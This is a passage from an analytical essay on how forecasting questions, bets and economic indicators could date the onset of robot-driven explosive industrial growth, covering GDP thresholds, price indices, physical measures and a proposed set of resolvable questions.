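| 4 | 175.1 | 44% |
| 5 | 428.4 | 145% |

Output rises by only 75% over the first four years, then more than doubles between years 4 and 5. The takeoff counts as fast, although the AI sector grows at the same rate throughout. If the sector only tripled each year, the takeoff would count as slow.

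Christiano's criterion does not specify what causes world output to double. Output could double through software and medicine while people still ran every factory, or through recovery from a war that had halved it. The criterion is also a late signal, because it compares two doublings that would both come well after growth had begun to accelerate.

The Metaculus question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) is based on this criterion. On 22 April 2025, 221 forecasters gave the four-year doubling a 57% chance of coming first. In September 2025, 45 forecasters gave a 61% chance of yes on *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022).

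The 57% is hard to reconcile with another forecast. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asks whether this will happen before 2050, when the 2018 question is also due to resolve. In October 2025, 92 forecasters gave it a 43% chance. A four-year doubling can't be more likely to come first by 2050 than to come by 2050 at all. One explanation is that people answering the 2018 question ignored futures in which neither doubling happens. If so, the two forecasts together imply about a 25% chance of a slow takeoff before 2050 (57% of 43%).

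### Thirty per cent in one year

Many questions about explosive growth use a threshold of 30% growth in a single year. This is the top of the range in a definition from Cotra's earlier work, described in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, that AI is transformative if it makes world output grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130% of* (2020) compares each year's output with the highest earlier level, which excludes recoveries. If output fell by 30% and returned to its earlier level the next year, it would grow by 43% that year without setting a new record.

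Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single* has the same threshold, with a deadline of 2035. The growth figure must be adjusted for inflation and can come from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United Nations or another "highly credible institution". One qualifying source is enough, so a reported 31% would count even if the other sources reported 27%. The creator may exclude sources that seem unreliable, so the resolution still depends partly on the creator's judgment.

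One trader called the idea preposterous because growth in the best year in decades was only 9%. Another replied that growth in 2021 was about 2.6% when measured from the previous peak. The market price was 25%, with 44 traders. In July 2025, the version for 2043 was at 45% on Manifold.

The Metaculus forecasts for explosive growth contradict each other, though their thresholds are perfectly clear:

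- The median year for first passing 130% was 2055, and Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at* (2020) displays the range beside it, with a one-in-four chance that it happens before December 2035.
- On Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product will*, 37 forecasters gave an 84.4% chance that it won't happen by 2043, which leaves less than 16% for the whole period.
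- The median on Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* was 11.3% on 19 August 2026, with only a one-in-four chance of more than 28.9% in any year this century.

Different small groups answered these questions at different times, which explains some of the gap. The scoring may explain more, because the 130% question is due to resolve in 2201 and nobody forecasting on it today can expect to see the answer.

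Some questions link growth to AI by when it occurs. On the question about human-level AI, 174 forecasters gave a 58% chance of a year with at least 30% growth within 15 years of its development. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* uses a 25% threshold, and in March 2025 its median forecast was about four years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Timing is weak evidence that AI caused the growth, and these questions also need a definition of human-level AI.

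Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) uses a long average, which a single odd year is less likely to push past the threshold. The median forecast, from 36 forecasters, was December 2052. The long average also delays detection. If growth jumped from 3% to 20% and stayed there, the ten-year average would pass 6% after two years, but after a jump to 10% it would take five.

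### Lags and revisions

In June 2026 the World Bank still marked its growth figure for 2025 as an estimate. A question about growth in 2039 therefore shouldn't resolve on the first day of 2040. Delay matters more the faster the economy grows. If output doubled every year, a year-old output figure would be half the current one.

Sources also give different growth figures for the same year. A trader on a Manifold market about 2025 cited a revised IMF figure of 3.3%, compared with the World Bank's 2.9%. The figures probably differ mainly because the World Bank combines countries at market exchange rates, while the IMF adjusts for price differences between countries, which gives China and India more weight. This gap of 0.4 points would change the answer to a question with a threshold of 3%, but probably not to one with a threshold of 30%.

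The most careful wording is in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which records a bet agreed in August between the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on one side, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho on the other. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. The terms name one series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

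Any release showing a qualifying quarter settles the bet at once, and later revisions don't reopen it. However, if the release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate. If the bureau abandons the series, an arbiter decides. The population figure must count only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if its probability of winning is 20%. His side presumably thinks the true probability is well above 20% and the other side thinks it is well below, so 20% isn't a joint forecast. The title includes "AI-driven", but the winning condition doesn't mention AI.

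### Prices when robots get cheap

Real growth is growth after removing price changes, and the adjustment gets difficult when some prices collapse. Suppose an economy makes only machines and haircuts and spends $50 billion on each. A year later, robot factories make ten times as many machines at a twentieth of the old price, while the number and price of haircuts haven't changed.

| Prices used | Output in year 1 | Output in year 2 | Growth |
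|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's own prices | $100 billion | $75 billion | −25% |
| Year 1 prices | $100 billion | $550 billion | 450% |
| Year 2 prices | $52.5 billion | $75 billion | 43% |
| Chained | – | – | 180% |

The chained figure is the geometric mean of the growth factors at old and new prices (√(5.5 × 1.43) ≈ 2.8). US statistics and the August 2026 bet use this method. A question asking whether this economy doubled in a year would resolve Yes at old prices or with the chained index, but No at new prices.

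If the same thing happened to machines the next year, chained growth would fall to about 121%, because machines would have dropped to a third of all spending and their growth would count for less. As long as machine prices fall faster than quantities rise, machines' weight in GDP will gradually shrink, and haircuts will come to dominate the growth rate.

A question that doesn't adjust for price changes is worse. In one Manifold market, people bet on how long US GDP in current dollars will take to double after AGI. High inflation could double that figure without any increase in output, and cheap robots could lower prices enough to shrink it during a boom.

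Official statistics might miss some output. The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for this in a bet. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if in some year by the end of 2044 world output was plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, "conceptually, as opposed to officially". He also wins if it halved. Quadrupling in twenty years takes growth of 7.2% a year.

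Caplan promises to count goods that AI systems make in outer space and never sell. Official figures would omit these goods, but his promise makes him the judge of his own bet. A forecasting platform would need to appoint a neutral judge to use the same rule.

### Growth in one country

World averages would hide a growth explosion that began in one country. Suppose output in the rest of the world grows by 2.5% in a year. For world output to grow by 30%, a country with a quarter of it, roughly the United States' share, would have to grow by about 112%. A country with a sixth, roughly China's share, would have to grow by about 168%. Either country could double its output in a year without world growth reaching the 30% that these questions require.

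Questions about a single country's output detect such growth sooner but have more false alarms. Ireland's official GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved assets such as patents there. A question about American output would also miss explosive growth in China.

War is a bigger problem for these tests because it can also cause rapid growth. Manifold's *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high* copies a Metaculus question on whether US growth will exceed 8.7% in any year before 2030, and gives that figure, from 1950, as the record. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis puts growth at 17% or more in each year from 1941 to 1943. The threshold still works, but the title is wrong. The wartime growth, which happened as millions of people took factory jobs, would probably also have met the 15% condition in the August 2026 bet.

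### Electricity, steel and machine tools

Physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours can be measured without a price index. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* quotes an earlier bet between Barnett and Ted Sanders that uses one of them, energy consumption. Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, either real world output or world primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous peak. He could therefore still win on energy if price adjustments hid a boom in output. His similar bet with Caplan covers output only.

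Energy forecasts are even less settled than output forecasts. On Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every*, the median was August 2082 with 39 forecasters. In a later copy, with 40 forecasters, it was August 2073.

Energy and electricity use can rise for reasons unrelated to factories, most obviously the growth of data centres. Data centres would grow during an intelligence explosion that never reached industry, which is the case the 2040 market excludes. Small numbers of robots would barely affect these statistics. If 100 million humanoids each drew 500 watts day and night, they would use about 1.4% of the world's electricity. Manufacturers would have to make thousands of times as many humanoids as they did in 2025 to reach that number.

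Late data are easier to handle for electricity than for GDP, since several bodies publish electricity totals. A Manifold question about data centres' share of world electricity relies on the International Energy Agency, but allows other sources if the agency hasn't published by 1 July 2032. The figures for data centres and for the world must then come from the same source. A trader pointed out that the share could also rise because total consumption fell.

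Steel output would respond even later. Those 100 million humanoids, at 70 kg each, would weigh 7 million tonnes, less than half a per cent of the world's yearly steel output even if they were made entirely of steel. Robots would cause a surge only once they started constructing buildings and heavy machinery. Steel output can also surge without robots, as it did in China, where it rose about eightfold between 2000 and 2020.

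Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, are more relevant to the hypothesis because factories use them to make other machines. But a simple count gives a small lathe the same weight as a large automatic machining centre. Most published totals are in money, which brings back the price problem. A fall in orders could also mean that robots had become better at using existing tools.

Value added covers every product and subtracts what a firm buys from others, so a steel beam isn't counted again as part of a factory. One of Forethought's estimates of the robot doubling time uses it. But value added falls when products get cheaper, while tonnes and kilowatt-hours don't. If value added and physical output both rose, that would be good evidence of an industrial boom, but it wouldn't show whether robots or people were doing the work.

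### AI 2027's robot economy

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and "most of the economy is automated by ~2029", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

In an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Rodriguez (2025) in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says he expects superintelligent AI to convert car factories to robot production, at first by coaching unskilled workers through their phones. The conversion could be about five times faster than American mobilisation in the Second World War. An economy of fully autonomous robots might eventually double every few weeks, or even every few hours.

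Kokotajlo's wartime comparison is ambiguous. If five times faster means a fifth of the doubling time of American tank and fighter factories, production would double every five to seven weeks. That is nearly as fast as the growth he expects only in the later stage, and about ten times Forethought's starting speed for robots, so he may just mean that converting the factories would take a fifth as long.

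Kokotajlo takes his upper limit from nature, where grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours. Forethought excludes bacteria because organisms that simple may be unable to build up to complex machines. The same objection applies to algae, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that fast doubling may get harder as things get bigger. By the September 2025 interview, his median date for superintelligence had moved from 2027 to 2029.

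In June 2025 Metaculus opened a forecasting series on the AI 2027 scenario. In *Forecast AI 2027*, ChristianWilliams (2025) says the series covers AI capabilities, the race between countries and government oversight. He names no milestone for robots, factories or output, but invites suggestions for claims that the series doesn't cover.

The claim that robots will double their output every few weeks by 2029 is easier to use than "most of the economy is automated," which has the same problem as Barnett's 90%. If the doubling happened, American GDP would probably pass the August 2026 bet's 15% threshold within a year or two, unless falling prices hid the growth or the factories were in another country.

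## Designing a set of questions that could date the onset

No single measure can date the onset, because output statistics don't show who did the work and an audit of one factory doesn't show that industry as a whole is growing. One option is to ask several overlapping questions and interpret the results together. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that such a bundle can track a vague idea better than any one of its questions, though it takes more work to write and can be dull to forecast.

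Sempere also explains why distant questions are hard even when their wording is clear. If a platform asks whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, forecasters have a reason to answer No, because a prize is worth less to people who are already unimaginably rich. A question about an industrial explosion has the same problem. Track records can also mislead. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, someone who always forecasts 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly forecasts 2% until the event happens, which takes fifty years on average. Forecasters have several methods for handling distant or disputed outcomes, each with its own weakness.

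### Ladders and checklists

Asking the same question at several thresholds gives a rough probability distribution instead of a forecast for one arbitrary cutoff. In June 2025, Manifold traders gave a 66% chance that at least 200,000 humanoid robots would be made before 2028 and a 43% chance of at least 500,000, which implies a 23% chance of a total in between. Another set of questions kept the number at 100,000 and varied the deadline. Traders gave a 74% chance of reaching it before 2028, 78% before 2029, 81% before 2030, and 81% before 2031. Taken literally, the last two prices imply no chance that the 100,000th humanoid will be made during 2030.

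These oddities arise because each rung is a separate market. Traders put 5,000 robots at 88% and 10,000 at 91%, so a trader could have bought Yes on 5,000 for 0.88 mana and No on 10,000 for 0.09. At least one of those shares has to pay out 1 mana, so the profit is at least 0.03 on a stake of 0.97. But the trader might have to wait until 2028 to collect that 3%, and few people would bother. Platforms can avoid the problem by asking for one forecast of the number of robots and calculating every rung from it.

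Low thresholds also go out of date, and the lowest in the Manifold series soon came to depend on which robots count. In a series meant to last until the late 2030s, the thresholds should increase by a roughly constant factor, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 million robots a year.

In a checklist question, forecasters predict how many conditions from a list will hold. One example is the Epoch AI series' question on whether there will be "a large diffusion" of robotics in the US household market before 2033, which is answered with a number of "Criteria Fulfilled". In October 2026 the community forecast on Metaculus was 3.71, from 18 forecasters. With a checklist, the question writer doesn't have to choose one definition of a large diffusion.

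A count of the conditions met doesn't show which ones they are. Two people who both expect four could be imagining quite different households. A count also gives every condition the same weight, which is a serious problem for dating the onset because one condition (that robots are doing the work) matters more than most of the others.

### Panels of judges

A panel can resolve questions that have no other resolution source. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list compiled by the consultancy Arb Research, includes questions that would depend on a "resolution council", like those that Metaculus may appoint. One is about how much money the Chinese government will spend on training AI models. No usable official figure is expected, so the council would make its best guess. Another is about the share of GDP that will go to salaries.

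The list also has a definition of automated labour that would suit the robot economy. A judge estimates how many fewer hours of human work it would take in a later year to produce the kinds of output people produced in 2023, or a close substitute. By this test, most of the secretarial work of 1960 is gone, because people type their own emails. The writers admit that each answer might need a small research project. Sempere adds that companies often redesign the product to suit the machine. A restaurant might change its menu before automating, for instance, which makes it hard to say whether the old work has been automated or the restaurant has become something else.

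Metaculus put some of these ideas into practice in *Future of AI* (2024), a series of 20 questions that runs until 2048. Most of the questions are based on Arb Research's list.

A panel needs good rules to resolve a question reliably. Manifold's *Bloomberg Odd Lots with Josh Wolfe* was about whether robotics would have its "ChatGPT moment" by the end of 2025. The investor Josh Wolfe had predicted one on a podcast, and the market was to resolve Yes if he or either of the podcast's two hosts publicly said that it had come. A single enthusiastic remark would have been enough for a Yes. If all three had lost interest in robots, the market would probably have resolved No, whatever the robots could do.

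The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks whether most of its expert panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel gave a median 80% chance of this happening before 2100. A majority rule protects against stray remarks, but the forecast is still about opinions, and the panelists of 2050 may be different people who define the term differently.

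Like the onset of a robot economy, the start of a recession has no clear date. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research chooses one, usually long afterward. In December 2008, it announced that a recession had started in December 2007. Its members use their judgement to weigh several published data series, and they can wait for revised data. The process is slow, but it's a good model for dating the onset.

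### Conditional questions

A conditional question links an event people can check soon to one they can't. For example, forecasters might estimate the chance of an onset by 2035 if a robot has passed some hard test by 2031, and the chance if none has.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find informative near-term events. The researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly specialists in AI risk, about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight skilled forecasters estimated how much each possible answer would change their own belief. The team then measured each question's value of information, which is how much learning its answer would change someone's belief on average, weighted by how likely each answer is.

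A simple version of the measure is easy to calculate. Let *u* be the present chance of the later outcome, *c* the chance that the near event happens, and *y* and *n* the chances of the later outcome with and without it. The expected change is

*c* · |*y* − *u*| + (1 − *c*) · |*n* − *u*|.

Suppose a forecaster gives the onset a 10% chance and thinks a robot has a 20% chance of passing the hard test. A pass would raise her forecast to 30%, and a failure would lower it to 5%, so the expected change in her forecast is 8 percentage points. Metaculus forecasters gave the $500 billion robot project a 60% chance of launching. If a launch would raise her forecast to 11% and no launch would lower it to 8.5%, the expected change is 1.2 points. She would learn far more from the test, even though the project would make bigger news.

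In the study, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. But even the best interview question would have removed only about 6% of the uncertainty about extinction, and the best popular question less than 0.3%. The estimates come from eight people making very quick judgements, and McCaslin and colleagues say the method takes a lot of labour. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative indicators to the public, each paired with the extinction question.

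People also disagree about what a near-term event would mean. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the most informative questions for a group worried about AI were mostly different from those for a group of sceptics. The worried group cared about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone can expect rapid progress on tests of AI systems and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they think the tests are a poor guide to it. On robots, Cotra and Lee agreed to watch humanoid production but disagreed about how much other evidence would count.

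Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for claims about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives might still predict more deaths if one passes, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. In the same way, a high probability of the onset given a $500 billion project wouldn't show that the project would cause the onset, because investors may put up that much money only once robots already work well.

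### Predicting the other group's median

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that can't be resolved or that take decades to resolve. The organiser splits good forecasters into two groups that can't talk to each other and scores each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

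Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also settle on an answer that takes no research. Suppose three people must forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all enter the same number. They could all enter zero without doing any work, and anyone who switched alone to a carefully researched figure would lose the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster who always works hard can stop the group from settling on zero, if the others know such a person is taking part and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer.

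Their experiment compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, including temperatures, share prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers told one group that they would reward accuracy, another that they would reward closeness to the forecasts of an expert panel, and a third that they wouldn't score its forecasts. The median error was almost the same for the two scored groups (−0.53 and −0.52 on a scale where lower is better), while the unscored group did worse, at −0.34. On another measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring.

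This shows that the method can make people try. It's weaker evidence that they would be right about 2035, because all the outcomes were less than a month away and anybody could look up the recent data. On a question about the onset, both groups might share the same mistaken picture of how factories work and still score very well. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) nevertheless recommends reciprocal methods for long-run risks, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

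Secret information is a bigger problem for questions about robots than it was for questions about the pandemic. A forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't, such as an engineer who has seen robots building robots, will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams find most things. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the team misses it only 0.5% of the time. But if the fact is about what happens inside a private robot factory, each member's chance might be 0.1%, and the team would miss it 95% of the time.

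### A worked set

The questions test the claim that robot-driven industrial growth begins by 2035, meaning by the end of that year. Growth takes time to appear in data, so the questions allow evidence up to 2037. An onset in 2035 would appear as a rise in output from 2035 through 2037, compared with 2034.

| Question | Resolves Yes if | Source | Fallback | Resolves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Before 2032, one robot model does 20 factory jobs drawn by lot on the day, with at most 15 failures in 500 attempts | Test report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Another country's national standards laboratory | End of 2032 |
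| Production | More than 10 million two-armed robots, on legs or wheels, ship worldwide in a calendar year up to 2037 | Any two of Counterpoint, IDC and Omdia | The International Federation of Robotics | End of 2038 |
| Labour | One site makes 100,000 two-armed robots or industrial arms in a calendar year up to 2037, with under 100,000 hours of human work | An independent auditor's report | Staff numbers and output in the owner's audited accounts, at 2,000 hours per worker | End of 2038 |
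| Output | Real manufacturing value added in China, the EU or the US rises 50% in three years, ending by 2037 | World Bank data at constant prices | The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) | End of 2039 |
| Productivity | Real manufacturing value added per worker rises 40% in three years in one of those economies, ending by 2037 | World Bank output divided by International Labour Organization employment figures | National labour surveys | End of 2039 |
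| Panel | Most of nine judges date the onset to 2035 or earlier | The panel's published decision | The remaining judges, if there are at least five | End of 2040 |

The first five questions resolve No if nobody has published evidence for a Yes by the date in the last column. If the panel has fewer than five judges left, administrators annul the question it was assigned.

In the capability test, each of the 20 jobs gets 25 attempts, so a robot that can't do one of them at all fails the test. Drawing the jobs by lot addresses a weakness that Epoch AI identified in most demonstrations, which is that the robots were trained for one task in one place. The criteria would forbid remote control, as well as any retraining between the draw and the test. A robot with a true failure rate of 5% would pass only about one time in fifty.

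The criteria would also set a minimum speed of 40% of a trained worker's pace. According to Epoch AI, robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but can make up for it by working 20 hours a day. At 40% of the human pace, a robot does as much in 20 hours as a person does in an eight-hour shift.

A maker will probably enter the test only when it expects to pass. If administrators annulled the question when nobody entered, it would rarely resolve No. If it resolves No by default, forecasters must also consider whether anyone will run the test, and a No is less informative because it may only mean that nobody did.

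An ordinary boom could also meet the production threshold. Bank of America forecasts, according to Fortune, that humanoid shipments will rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, or by about 90% a year. At that pace, they would pass 10 million in 2034. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could bring humanoid production close to 10 million by 2030 with ordinary human workers. So a Yes means only that there are enough robots to matter. Of the questions in the set, this one is best suited to having several thresholds, at 3, 30 and 100 million.

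The labour limit is one hour per robot, down from four in the earlier question about a robot factory with fewer than 20 workers. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that ordinary workers in very large factories would need at least 8 hours per robot. But Forethought guesses that AI direction could double the output of workers and triple that of firms. If both happened, the 8 hours would fall to about 1.3, so a factory whose workers take instructions from AI through headsets could meet the four-hour limit. The earlier question's rules on which hours count and which parts the site must make would still apply. A company might also cut its hours by designing a robot with fewer parts, as in Sempere's restaurant, but that needn't be a loophole if the simpler robot can still do industrial work.

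A rise in output of 50% in three years means growth of 14.5% a year. If output per worker rises by 40% over those years, the workforce grows by only about 7%. The World Bank and UNIDO both depend on figures from national statistical offices, so naming one as the fallback for the other protects against a discontinued series but not against bad numbers from a government.

### Testing the set on five cases

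The table gives the likely answers in five awkward situations. The last row is a control, in which robots do drive growth and the statistics are good. The table omits the panel because its answer would depend on how the judges weighed the same evidence.

| Case | Capability | Production | Labour | Output | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime build-up by human workers | No | Maybe | No | Yes | No |
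| Ordinary boom in one country | No | No | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Many cheap robots, little output | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | No | No |
| AI-directed human labour | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real loop, poor statistics | Maybe | No | No | No | No |
| Real loop, good statistics | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A war would make the output question resolve Yes first. American GDP grew by 60% or more over the three years from 1941 to 1943, and manufacturing can grow faster than the rest of a war economy. The production question might also resolve Yes if the armies wanted robots. The productivity question should resolve No, since the extra output would come mostly from extra workers. Longer hours would raise output per worker somewhat. If a factory moved its staff from 40 to 48 hours a week, output per worker would rise by 20% with no change in hourly output, so a threshold of 40% leaves some room.

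An ordinary boom in one country can also produce a false positive on the output question. The risk is greatest in China, where manufacturing could grow quickly because of exports or a building boom, and productivity could rise quickly too if workers left old workshops for modern plants. Restricting the question to three large economies at least excludes cases like Ireland's, where companies moved assets on paper. The set considers each economy separately because a robot boom confined to one country is still an onset.

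The cheap-robot case can produce a Yes on three of the five questions at once. If machines assembled 10 million two-armed robots a year for homes, shops and trade fairs, and each sold for $20,000, they would bring in $200 billion. That is about 8% of the value that US manufacturing added in 2022, even before subtracting the cost of parts. This would be a big industry, but it would fall far short of a 50% rise in output. The Metaculus question about a cheap robot that learns from video could therefore resolve Yes with or without an industrial explosion.

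AI-directed human labour is the hardest of the false alarms to spot in official data, because it raises both output and output per worker, as robots would. Only the production and labour questions can show that people are still doing the physical work. Whether this is a false alarm depends on the claim. Forethought counts AI-directed labour as part of the explosion, but for a claim about robot-driven growth, the questions should not date the onset yet.

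The set would almost completely miss a hidden loop, in which a company builds robots for its own factories and ships none. The company can refuse an audit, and its accounts may not list the site separately. If the price of its machines collapses, the output figures may hardly move, and its government may publish them late or not at all. The capability question might still resolve Yes, but that wouldn't show that the robots were making anything.

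If a country concealed its factory output, customs data in Australia and Brazil would still show how much iron ore it bought. But ore shipments would stand out from an ordinary construction boom only once robots were building factories on a huge scale, so this evidence would also come late. The panel is the better safeguard, because in 2040 its judges could use revised statistics, leaked documents and kinds of evidence that nobody thought to name in 2026. They would still miss the onset if the country had kept it secret until then.

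### Combining the answers

The labour and output questions are enough to separate the cases in the table, because only the well-measured loop gets a Yes on both. But real situations can be mixtures. A wartime economy might have one showpiece plant that passes the labour test, and the productivity question would then show that this is a false alarm. If AI-directed workers were also raising output everywhere, the same plant could pass the labour, output and productivity tests, and only a low robot count would show the false alarm.

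The most reliable rule is therefore to declare an onset when the questions on production, labour, output and productivity all resolve Yes. The labour, output and productivity questions must do so for the same economy, and the output and productivity questions over the same three years. The onset is the first year of the earliest three-year period that qualifies.

The questions could still give a false positive if AI-directed workers raised output across an economy while people, not robots, made most of the 10 million robots and a single plant ran almost unstaffed. This is plausible if robot factories emerge gradually, as Forethought expects. It would help to add thresholds to the labour question for when almost unstaffed plants make a tenth of the world's robots and when they make half, though auditing half the world's production would be much harder than auditing one plant.

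A checklist score would work less well than this rule. If three Yes answers out of five counted as an onset, the cheap-robot case could count as one without any growth in industry.

The combined rule also needs its own question, because its probability can't be calculated from the separate forecasts. Suppose forecasters give production 30%, labour 20%, and output and productivity 10% each. The chance of all four could be anywhere from zero to 10%. It would be 0.06% if the four were independent, but they surely aren't, since the same robots would cause all of them.

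The set also needs a rule for annulled questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* gives an 8% annulment rate for Metaculus. At that rate, a set of six questions would have a 39% chance of losing at least one, if annulments were independent. The combined question should resolve No as soon as any of its four parts does, even if another part has been annulled. If a part has been annulled and the rest all resolve Yes, the panel should decide.

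The set would date an early onset sooner than a late one. If growth began in 2029, the output figures for 2031 would complete the three-year period, and the answer could be available in 2033. The set could not date an onset in 2035 until 2038 or 2039, and by then forecasters might have little use for their winnings.

Conditional and reciprocal questions can provide some feedback before the panel reports in 2040. The capability question resolves by the end of 2032, so a platform could ask now for forecasts on the combined question conditional on a pass and on a failure, to see how much forecasters think a pass would matter. Two separate groups could also forecast the panel's verdict each year and be scored against each other's medians. Their scores would arrive within weeks, but would measure only agreement between the groups until the panel reported.
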